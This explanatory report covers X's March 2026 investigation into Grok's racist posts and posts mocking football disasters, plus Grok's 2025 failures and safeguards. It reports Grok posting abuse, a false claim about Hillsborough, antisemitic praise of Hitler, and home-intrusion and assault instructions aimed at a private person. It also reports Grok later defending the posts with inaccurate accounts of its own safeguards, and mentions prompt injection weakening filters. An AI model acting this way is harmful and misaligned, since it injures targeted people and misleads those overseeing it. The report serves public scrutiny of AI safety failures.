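# X's March 2026 investigation of racist Grok posts and the record of Grok safety failures

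## What is Grok, and where can its output be controlled?

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and also the name of the family of AI models it is built on. These are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and so can write answers to questions. People can use Grok on its website, in its phone apps, and on the social network X, formerly Twitter, where the @grok account replies publicly to users who mention it. In March 2026, X was investigating racist posts from the chatbot.

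Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and founded xAI in March 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the company that runs X. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI that July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* treats the names xAI and SpaceXAI as interchangeable. Here, "xAI" means the developer, whatever its name was at the time.

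The developer and the social network remained separate companies under common ownership. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's published account of how it tested the model and what the tests found, still described Grok 4 as "deployed by X Corp. on the X platform". The distinction is important to some regulators because the laws they enforce apply to platforms. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The European Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against very large platforms, which must assess and reduce systemic risks.

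### A chatbot that answers in public

X users have been able to call on Grok inside a conversation since about March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported the feature as new. When someone includes "@grok" in a post or reply, the model receives the request and the surrounding conversation, and its answer appears in the thread as a post from @grok. Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) explains that @grok is technically an ordinary account. It does not follow general users, so it cannot see or answer posts from private accounts.

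The meaning of a request to Grok depends mostly on the thread. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of people asking Grok to verify things, warns its coders that the wording is almost always just "is this true?" and is uninformative by itself. Grok therefore has to rely on the post above, which someone else wrote, so its input can include a hoax or a slur that the person asking never typed.

A bad answer from @grok is public as soon as it appears, under the chatbot's own name, and it may insult someone in the same thread who never asked for anything. Only the user sees a private chatbot's answer, unless they copy it elsewhere.

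*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of such posts over three months. At that rate, Grok would post roughly 4.4 million replies a week. Few replies reach many people, and half had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. But a fault that affected one reply in a thousand would still put more than four thousand bad posts on X every week, and any of them could reach a wider audience through a screenshot.

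Mei and colleagues also sorted 41,735 English-language interactions by what the user wanted. Users sought information in about half of them, a fact-check in 21.7%, and an opinion or advice in 12.8%. Another 12.4% were creative or generative requests. A request to write something offensive would fit best in the last group.

### Six points of control

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output, and it can be applied at six points: training, the system prompt, a filter on the request, a filter on the reply, limits on who may use a feature, and removal after publication. To see how these fit together, suppose someone posts that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a stranger replies "@grok is this true?" Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, which summarizes a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, reports that that question was the most common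 message to Grok in the six months after its integration into X.

xAI trains the model long before a user types anything, using public internet text, data from contractors and other third parties, user data, and material it generates itself. According to X's help page, X may also share public posts and people's exchanges with Grok for this purpose. In training, the model learns facts, such as that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon, but it can also learn slurs and conspiracy theories if xAI's data filtering lets them through.

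Further training then shapes how the model behaves. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trained the model on examples that reason through a refusal policy. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, to sharpen the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Under the policy, the model should refuse requests "with a clear intent to violate the law" without refusing too many that are merely sensitive or controversial. The policy clearly allows the Great Wall question. A request for a cruel joke is harder to classify, because cruelty is often lawful and a policy based on lawbreaking does not obviously cover it.

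xAI tests the result with several thousand requests that a model ought to refuse, in six languages, and has another model grade the answers. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) the two versions of that model answered 7% and 5% of them. The earlier figure for Grok 4 had been zero, but xAI disclosed in the later card that by mistake its previous tests had used only the English prompts. None of these numbers measures @grok directly. The Grok 4 tests covered the web version and the version sold to businesses, the Grok 4.1 card mentions only the website and apps, and the test requests are single messages with no thread of strangers' posts above them.

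The next place to control output is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before it sees any user's message. Operators can use it to set tone and length, specify which tools to use, and forbid things. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces one that xAI wrote for the Grok 4 app. Its instructions included asking for confirmation before generating an image and rejecting outright any vulgar earlier Grok output that turned up in search results. For the Great Wall question, an operator might use the system prompt to request two plain sentences and no lecture. Operators can change a system prompt far more quickly than they can retrain a model, and the effect can be large. xAI reported that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once the refusal policy was in the system prompt.

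xAI publishes system prompts, which is to its credit, though the published text is an uncertain guide to what @grok runs on. The company's public code page, under the name SpaceXAI, includes a collection of prompts for the chat assistant and for "the `@grok` bot on X". In September 2026 that collection showed its last update as 18 November 2025. Either the instructions had not changed in ten months or the company had stopped posting the changes, and an outsider cannot tell which. There was already reason for doubt in July 2025, when the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI had blamed for antisemitic replies appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

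Even a complete prompt would leave much of Grok's output unexplained. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares several companies' products and concludes that public evidence cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training data, search system, tools or text-generation settings.

A filter, which is software separate from the model, can block a request before the model writes anything or block a reply before it is published. xAI's model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 describe filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Neither card lists hate speech, but both lists give examples and may be incomplete. The published measurements cover only biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and almost none for chemistry. When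 the requests included a prompt injection, which is text planted to override the system's instructions, the filter missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests.

A filter that checks only the user's own words would rightly allow the question "Is this true?", but it would also allow the same question under a post full of racial abuse.

The model now composes its answer. According to X's help page, Grok can decide whether to search public X posts and the web first. For the Great Wall question, it might find an astronaut's account or a thread of people joking. The search adds text after the request has passed its filter, and that text can lead to a harmful answer. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that the material Grok aggregates probably contributed to its hate speech in July 2025, along with its training and instructions.

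A reply filter has the advantage of checking the actual words that would be posted, whatever produced them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's announcement of 8 July 2025 that it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The wording suggests a reply filter, but it doesn't specify a mechanism and would also fit a change to the model's instructions. Reply filters also block some acceptable replies. A crude one would block a reply that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive, but let through the sentence about the Great Wall.

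Limits on who may use a feature reduce the number of people who can request an output, without changing the output itself. The software can apply them before the request reaches the model. When xAI opened Grok 4 to all X users in August 2025, it gave non-paying users a smaller allowance. Roboin noted that by January 2026, a free account that asked @grok to generate or edit an image might get no reply. That restriction came after users had obtained non-consensual intimate images, meaning sexual or undressed pictures of real people made or shared without their consent. The stranger asking about the Great Wall needs only a public account and some allowance left.

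Once the answer is posted on X, the only remaining control is to remove it. In the same July 2025 statement, xAI said that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". Removing a post doesn't help if people have already read it or saved a copy. A missing reply also doesn't prove that a moderator removed it. When Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve their sample of replies after 48 hours, they could get only 85%, and in most of the missing cases they checked by hand, the user's own post was gone too. If the stranger deletes the question, @grok's answer about the Great Wall may well disappear too.

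### What xAI said it wanted

xAI has been open about the character it wanted for the product. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the launch text of November 2023, describes a chatbot modeled after *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, with "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and advises people who hate humor not to use it. It would also answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Musk advertised that willingness by sharing a screenshot in which Grok gave instructions for making cocaine.

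Musk was complaining about rival chatbots before Grok existed. In an April 2023 interview, he objected that OpenAI's ChatGPT was learning to be politically correct. In July 2023, he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and promised that xAI's would be "maximally truth-seeking". He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with lying, was deadly, and he said that Grok was not woke.

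xAI also set out more serious aims in the launch text. It wanted to build tools that people of all backgrounds and political views would find useful, and to empower users "subject to the law", much the same limit that its refusal policy set two years later. It promised to work on safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use", which are far more severe than rude posts. By August 2025 it was also testing Grok 4 for political bias, reasoning that a biased model deployed on X might alter public discourse. In June 2026 X's help page still said Grok had a rebellious streak, while listing balanced and politically unbiased answers among its aims.

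All of this describes what the company said it wanted Grok to be like, not how any particular model behaved.

### Which model was running

xAI replaces its models every few months, so "Grok" was not the same thing in each of the episodes. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the current flagship when @grok published antisemitic posts on 8 July 2025. The company presented Grok 4 the following evening and did not mention the posts in its hour-long demonstration, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) observed. In January 2026 the newest main model was Grok 4.1, which had come out in November. Its faster variant was still on offer in Grok's web app in mid-February, when the tests in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) took place. Grok 4.20 arrived later that month and was the current model in March. Its model card carries the date 7 April 2026, after the posts that X was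 investigating.

None of this establishes which model wrote @grok's replies. A company can run one model in its app and a cheaper or older one behind a busy public account, and xAI's documents do not rule that out. In its July 2025 apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed a change in software "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok" but did not name the model. The strongest evidence is the Grok 4 card, which says X Corp. deployed that model on X, but this could refer to either the @grok account or X's private Grok chat. The public record is even thinner for January and March 2026. In each case, xAI's flagship model at the time is only a reasonable guess.

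## What did Grok post in March 2026, and what did X do about it?

In early March 2026, X users asked @grok for "vulgar" comments about people and groups they disliked, and the chatbot posted them. On Sunday 8 March, Sky News reported that the posts included racist abuse aimed at religions and insults about fatal football disasters. Liverpool and Manchester United asked X to remove posts, and the UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". On Monday, an X executive told MPs that the company's engineers were investigating. No findings from that investigation are publicly known.

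### The craze for "vulgar" posts

Some of the first targets were famous people. TodayOnChain's *Grok’s Vulgar Roasts of Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer Go Viral on X*, which summarizes a story by the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph, describes users asking Grok for "extremely vulgar" roasts, or comic insults, of Elon Musk and the prime ministers of Israel and the UK. Grok wrote all three. It mocked Musk's looks and businesses, and Musk replied, "Only Grok speaks the truth."

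*Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026), Sky's main written report of 8 March, ends with that reply, which Musk had written the day before: "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe." Because the quotation follows an account of the racist and football posts, it reads like a defence of them. According to Cointelegraph, however, Musk was responding to an insult about himself. He was clearly happy for Grok to be rude, but it is unknown whether he had seen what it was writing about Islam or Hillsborough.

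Harris said the trend had grown "in recent days", and news reports quote a few of the users' requests. In *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*, a GB News report, Vurley (2026) quotes a user who asked for a post about Liverpool fans and told Grok "don't hold back". A Celtic-branded account used the same phrase when asking for something vulgar about Rangers, Celtic's rivals in Glasgow. Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* quotes a request to "really try to offend" a rival club's supporters.

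These users asked openly for abuse and didn't trick the model into producing it. At least one named the disasters to be mocked. Even a filter that read only the users' messages could have found signs of what they wanted.

### The posts about Islam and Hinduism

The posts about religion were potentially more serious, because hate-speech rules generally protect religious groups and not football supporters, but the least is known about them. Harris wrote that Sky had analysed Grok's public replies and found profanities that disparaged Islam and Hinduism with "racist vitriol". He did not reproduce the posts, say how many Sky had found or describe what users had typed to get them.

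Business Today (2026) added that X users had circulated screenshots of offensive remarks about religion. But its account is second-hand, and its mention of "racially insensitive remarks about traffic incidents" is probably a garbled reference to posts about a footballer's death in a car crash.

The evidence is mostly a description by one news organisation, Sky, of posts it said it had read. This is fairly good evidence that such posts existed, because @grok's replies are public, so Sky's reporters could read them directly, and X deleted posts that Sky flagged. But Sky published neither a count nor a sampling method, so its description cannot establish how common the posts were among Grok's millions of weekly replies. It is also unclear whether the posts attacked religious doctrines, the people who hold them, or both.

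Other coverage often omitted these posts or merged them with the football ones. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, a version of the same report on Sky's sports site, did not mention Islam or Hinduism. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. It created two entries on the Grok posts, OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) and OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026). The second called the posts about disasters "hate-filled, racist", but nothing in Harris's account of those posts concerns race, and he describes them as attacking clubs, supporters and a city.

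### The posts about football disasters

English football had this kind of abuse long before chatbots. Supporters call it tragedy chanting, which means singing about a disaster that killed people connected with the other team. Sports Illustrated recalls that the managers of Manchester United and Liverpool jointly appealed against it in March 2023, without much effect. In February 2026, Nottingham Forest still had to warn its own fans about it before a visit from Liverpool. In March 2026, fans could get xAI's account to write the abuse and publish it under the account's name instead of their own.

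The reports describe posts about five events.

| Event | What happened | What Grok reportedly posted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich air disaster, 1958 | A plane crash killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players | Vulgar comments about the crash | Harris |
| Ibrox, 1971 | A crush at Rangers' stadium killed 66 people | A claim that Rangers was to blame | Harris |
| Heysel, 1985 | 39 people, most of them Juventus supporters, died before a final against Liverpool in Brussels | Slurs against Liverpool fans, after a request that named both Heysel and Hillsborough | Vurley |
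| Hillsborough, 1989 | A crush at a stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool fans | A false claim that the fans were to blame, with insults about their city | Harris |
| Death of Diogo Jota, 2025 | The Liverpool forward, aged 28, died in a car crash with his brother | Mockery of his death | Vurley |

The Hillsborough post was both false and cruel. After the crush, at a cup semi-final in April 1989, the police blamed Liverpool supporters. The first inquests, which are coroners' hearings into how people died, ended in verdicts of accidental death. The victims' families campaigned for decades, and in 2012 the High Court quashed those verdicts. In April 2016 the jury at new inquests concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The jury also found that the supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the danger outside the ground, which contradicts Grok's post. The inquests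 covered 96 deaths, and the 97th victim died of his injuries in 2021.

The user had asked Grok for an insult, so the post doesn't show that Grok would have given the same answer to a plain question about Hillsborough. It may have written a slander it would have corrected in another conversation. But many people on X use Grok to check facts, and someone who saw the post in a screenshot might not know about the request.

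Ian Byrne, the Labour MP for Liverpool West Derby, was at the 1989 Hillsborough disaster and has worked on teaching people about it. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* quotes him objecting that a hugely powerful platform could "perpetuate lies and smears". He was objecting to falsehoods as well as offensiveness, and such falsehoods are difficult to reconcile with the aim of "maximally truth-seeking" AI that Musk had announced in 2023.

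### Sunday 8 March

The news that X was "urgently" investigating came from a short video on Sky's X account. In it, Rob Harris said X and its safety teams were looking into Grok's role in the posts, according to Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the video, and neither X nor xAI immediately responded to its request for comment. Harris's written report that day did not mention an investigation.

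Other outlets were less careful. Vurley stated as fact that X had launched an investigation, while Business Today cited Sky by way of Reuters. Several headlines about an investigation that Sunday relied on one reporter's account, which cited no named person at X. X confirmed the next day that it was investigating, so the account was right, at least in outline.

The clubs' complaints became public through separate reports. Dan Sheldon of The Athletic wrote, in a passage quoted by the fan site Empire of the Kop (2026), that Liverpool and Manchester United were trying to have posts about Hillsborough, Munich and Jota removed. Liverpool confirmed to Sky that it had complained. Harris reported Manchester United's complaint with the phrase "Sky News understands", which journalists use for information from unnamed sources. He added that Rangers and Ofcom were aware of the posts, but did not report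 a complaint from Rangers.

The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Sky and the BBC the same statement. A spokesperson called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said they went against "British values and decency". The spokesperson added that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content, and that such services must prevent illegal material, including hatred. The spokesperson did not say that any of Grok's posts were illegal.

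It is also uncertain which posts the department meant, because its statement refers only to "these posts". Sky's headline applied the condemnation to the posts about the football disasters, but in Harris's text it comes straight after the paragraph on Islam and Hinduism.

Reports differ on when the posts came down. Vurley's article, last updated at 14:46 on Sunday, said the offensive posts reportedly remained visible despite the clubs' requests. A local radio station's copy of Harris's report, timed at 14:40, said X had already deleted the posts Sky had flagged. Sports Illustrated wrote that the posts the clubs had complained about disappeared later the same day. Inside World Football could still see some on Monday.

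The outlets were probably following different posts, which would make their accounts compatible. X removed examples that a broadcaster or a football club had pointed out, while others stayed up for at least another day. Sports Illustrated's headline, in which the two clubs "defeat" Musk, therefore overstates what they achieved, which was to get particular posts deleted. Harris noted that, as of Sunday, X had announced no change that would stop Grok from writing more.

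Removing posts this way also favours people who can get a platform to respond. Harris did not name any Muslim or Hindu organisation that had complained to X, or say whether any of the posts X deleted for Sky were about religion.

### Requests that got no answer

Sky noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were going unanswered. Harris suggested that this "potentially indicates" that someone had programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms.

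Requests containing the word "vulgar" may have been blocked deliberately, and a word filter or a new line in the system prompt would have been a quick way to do it. But @grok often doesn't reply anyway. Mei and colleagues found that more than a third of requests went unanswered in 2025. Testing for a filter would require sending many matched requests, with and without the word "vulgar", and comparing the results. Harris described no such test, and neither company announced a filter.

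If xAI did block the word, the block would have been narrow, because a user could still ask for a "savage" or "brutal" roast, or write "don't hold back," which contains no suspicious word.

### What Grok wrote about its own posts

While X and xAI said little, Grok replied to people who complained, and news outlets quoted its replies almost as they would a spokesperson's. When one user objected to the abuse of Liverpool fans, Grok wrote, "This doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law." It said that, to qualify, speech must stir up hatred against a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and that "Football club fans aren't protected."

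This legal argument was incomplete. Harris pointed out that the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, has been prosecuting fans for chants that mock Hillsborough. Speech can therefore lead to a criminal charge without being hate speech. Grok's reply acknowledged those cases but called its own post an exaggerated response to a request for "vulgar football banter" and said the context was different. The argument also does not apply to the posts about Islam and Hinduism, because Grok had listed religion among the characteristics that the law protects.

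In another reply, quoted by Inside World Football, Grok wrote that users had explicitly asked for vulgar roasts and that "I follow prompts to deliver without added censorship." It added that X had removed the posts after complaints and that there had been "No initiation of harm on my end."

A language model produces a sentence like that the same way it produces a roast, by composing text that fits the conversation. Grok cannot observe its own training or the filters around it, and nothing suggests that anyone gave it xAI's engineering records. It can search X, so it may have been repeating what users were already saying. The claim that users had asked for the insults is true, but journalists knew that from the requests themselves. The claim that Grok works "without added censorship" conflicts with the refusal policy and several filters that xAI had documented. The statement that X had removed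 the posts was only partly right, since Inside World Football found others still visible.

These replies show that @grok kept defending the abuse in public after people objected to it, but they are not evidence of why it wrote the abuse.

### What X told Parliament

X responded on the record on Monday 9 March, at a hearing the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had called to take evidence from X, Meta and TikTok on foreign disinformation. X's witness was Wifredo Fernández, who heads its government affairs team for the Americas.

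Near the end of the hearing, the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, brought up the "appalling and offensive" messages about Hillsborough. Fernández gave a two-sentence reply, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026). He said he understood that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses" and that "we actioned those posts in accordance with our policies". He also said engineering teams were "investigating the issue to ensure that it does not happen again". Thornberry then moved on to the National Security Act.

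In its brief answer, X acknowledged that Grok had written unacceptable posts, which meant at least some of the screenshots were real, and confirmed that there was an investigation. Both points had been unresolved on Sunday.

"Actioned" could mean something other than "deleted". In a letter to MPs the following month, Fernández listed X's possible enforcement actions as removing content, suspending accounts, limiting how many people see something, and adding labels or warnings. Earlier in the same hearing, Thornberry had asked whether X had finally closed some 1,300 accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists and were apparently run from Iran. Fernández replied that X had "actioned a number of accounts", without saying whether it had closed them. He also did not say which policy Grok's posts had broken, how many posts there were, or whether the engineers worked for X or for xAI.

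No one asked him about religion either. Carroll (2026) noted in the Sky article *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* that Grok had also abused Islam and Hinduism, but Thornberry asked only about Hillsborough. X's only known account of the episode under parliamentary questioning therefore includes nothing specific about the posts that Sky had called racist.

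A moment earlier, when asked about the sexualized images Grok had produced that winter, Fernández had also assured MPs that X had taken "a whole host of measures" to prevent a repeat. The new posts show that the work that followed the image scandal had not stopped @grok from publishing abusive text. They do not show that his assurance about images was false, because safeguards on photo editing may not affect what Grok writes.

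The MPs also complained that they had struggled to find anyone at X in Britain to talk to. One contact was on maternity leave, and another seemed to Thornberry to be a bot. Fernández said the second was a team email address and offered to take reports himself.

### What became of the investigation

Fernández appeared before Parliament again on 24 March, this time at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, had sat in as a guest on 9 March and heard his answer about Hillsborough. Members pressed him on Grok's sexualized images and on a reported case in which it had explained how to stalk a former partner. In the 125 numbered questions in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), nobody asked what the engineers had found out about the March posts, and Fernández did not volunteer it.

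Fernández did not say in his written follow-up of 24 April either, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (2026). He was replying to a question about protecting women and girls from misuse of Grok, so the letter was not the obvious place for findings on racist text. He did write that X's rules cover AI-generated material, including posts by "xAI's @Grok account", and that violations can lead to removal or suspension. Those rules forbid targeted abuse, harassment and attacks on people because of protected characteristics. They therefore do not exempt posts like those in March just because a machine wrote them at a user's request.

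The letter is less direct about how Grok works. Fernández wrote that "X understands" that xAI has trained its models to decline harmful requests, given them instructions to refuse, and put filters on "certain risk categories". He did not say whether racist abuse was one of those categories, which of these measures had failed in March, or whether xAI had changed any of them as a result.

The government took no known step beyond the statement of 8 March. In April an MP asked what ministers had discussed with Ofcom about enforcement against X over illegal content from Grok. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan answered that enforcement decisions were for Ofcom alone (*Grok*, Narayan, 2026). In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Ofcom was still voicing concern about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, but that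 warning was about moderation across the platform.

Neither X nor xAI is known to have published a report on the March posts or named their cause. By contrast, xAI published an apology and an explanation within days of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. There is also no known Ofcom decision about the March posts, and no sign that Liverpool or Manchester United did more than ask for posts to be removed. X may have finished its investigation and fixed the fault without announcing it, or it may equally have dropped the investigation once the complaints stopped.

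## What went wrong with Grok's text replies in 2025, and how did xAI explain it?

xAI and its leaders gave explanations for most of Grok's text failures in 2025, but X never explained the racist posts of March 2026. In February and May 2025, xAI blamed unapproved changes to the system prompt. In July, after Grok praised Hitler, it blamed old instructions that a software update had restored. In November, Musk blamed users. The July explanation is by far the most detailed, and outsiders can check some of it.

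### Unapproved instructions in February and May

In February 2025, X users asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and to show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that an employee had added it. According to Czopek, he blamed a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", said Musk had played no part, and said xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

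In a since-deleted post reproduced in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025), Babuschkin also argued that critics were making too much of one employee who had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said xAI deliberately left its prompts readable so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. That openness helped users find the instruction. But by his account, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else at xAI agreeing to it.

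Something similar happened on 14 May, when Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that the country is organizing the killing of white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a paragraph on farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. In the same reply, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it. So whatever had changed was more effective at making Grok raise the topic than at making it endorse the claim.

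The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. After ignoring reporters for more than a day, xAI announced "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the day of the replies. According to the statement, which 404 Media added to *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the person responsible.

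Independent researchers then tested whether such a change could have this effect. They began their prompts with text telling the model to treat the genocide claims as true and to cite the chant "Kill the Boer", and got replies similar to Grok's (Informed Comment, 2025). The result supports xAI's account of the mechanism, though it cannot show who made the change or why.

xAI's explanation of an unauthorized change fits the next failure less well, because xAI had described a change about one political topic. Also in mid-May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", though it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable in the same answer. Grok later attributed the reply to the unauthorized change, but its own account is weak evidence.

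Grok's ordinary instructions are another possible cause. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes the prompt xAI published on 16 May, after the genocide replies. The prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Grok's reply about the Holocaust had attributed the six million figure to "mainstream sources" before doubting it. The similar wording suggests a link, but nobody is known to have tested whether that instruction was enough to produce the reply.

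### The July update

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", though research supported the answer. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, which he defined as politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that users' replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

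On Friday 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and said users should notice a difference. By Sunday evening, xAI had rewritten the published system prompt. xAI now told Grok to treat opinions it took from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. According to Fortune (2025), the previous prompt had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to the media. Business Today (2025) noted that xAI might also have made changes it had not published.

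Users noticed a difference. *No, Grok, No*, by the AI blogger thezvi, collects examples, starting with a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In another thread, a viral post said that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok what there was to know. Grok brought up anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity, and when someone asked whether a particular group was behind this, it named Jewish executives.

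The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters later tested the new prompt by putting 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of xAI's published instructions. With the May version, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July version, it said the left had been. A few lines of text could therefore change Grok's answer to a factual question. But the reporters asked their questions directly, not in a thread of angry posts from strangers, so their test is a poor guide to what happened next.

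### The posts of 8 July

A troll account on X under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". On 8 July, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The phrase comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames.

Grok also misidentified the woman. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appeared to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods, and found no apparent link between the woman and the account. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged the mistake several times when users pointed it out, then returned to making antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

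When users asked about its remark on the surname, Grok explained the meme and endorsed it. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, soon noticed and posted that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Another reply endorsed the methods of the Holocaust. Neo-Nazi accounts then competed to get worse answers out of Grok.

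Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. At least one of these replies seems to have followed a trick question that asked it to choose between two offensive names. thezvi did not accept this as an excuse, because Grok had embraced the name, describing itself as engineered for "maximum based output". "Based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for being unapologetic about one's opinions.

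Some of the abuse targeted private individuals. Users asked Grok how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and policy researcher who often argues about politics on X, and how to rape him. Grok gave detailed answers and used the times of his recent posts to estimate when he would be asleep. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts and that he was considering legal action against X.

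In Polish, Grok wrote obscene attacks on Prime Minister Donald Tusk and his wife. It also insulted Pope John Paul II and Tusk's opponents in the Law and Justice party. In Turkish, it abused President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

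thezvi points out that even on that day, Grok was still giving ordinary answers in other threads, including some critical of President Trump. He also warns that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply. People shared the worst examples, and some users had worked hard to get them, so it is impossible to estimate from screenshots how much of Grok's output was extremist. This hardly excuses the surname remark, though, which Grok made before the crowd arrived.

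By Tuesday afternoon in the US, Grok had stopped posting text replies publicly. It answered with images for a while, then stopped doing that too.

### Musk's explanation and xAI's

Musk gave the first explanation, on 9 July. In a post quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer reported that he later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok". A regression is a software change that breaks something that used to work.

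xAI's apology followed on 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) called it rare for the company, and it was unusually specific. In its technical statement, xAI (2025) said that at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July it had updated "an upstream code path for @grok", meaning software that handles a request before it reaches the model. The update had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to receive. xAI switched @grok off at about 3:13 PM the next day, 16 hours later, and then deleted the old instructions.

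To find out which of the restored lines caused the fault, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the fault goes away, and it named three lines. One said that Grok would "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what was already in the original post.

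These explanations are partly compatible. If old instructions made Grok imitate the people it was talking to, it would have been too compliant, and "regression" is a fair word for the return of those instructions. But Musk emphasised users' manipulation of Grok, while xAI emphasised its own update. The surname remark favours xAI's explanation because, as far as anyone has shown, the user had only asked who a woman was.

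### How an extremist thread produces an extremist reply

The second and third instructions caused trouble because of the way the model receives a thread. They look harmless, since a company might well want a chatbot on a social network to joke with people who are joking and to avoid repeating what everyone has just read.

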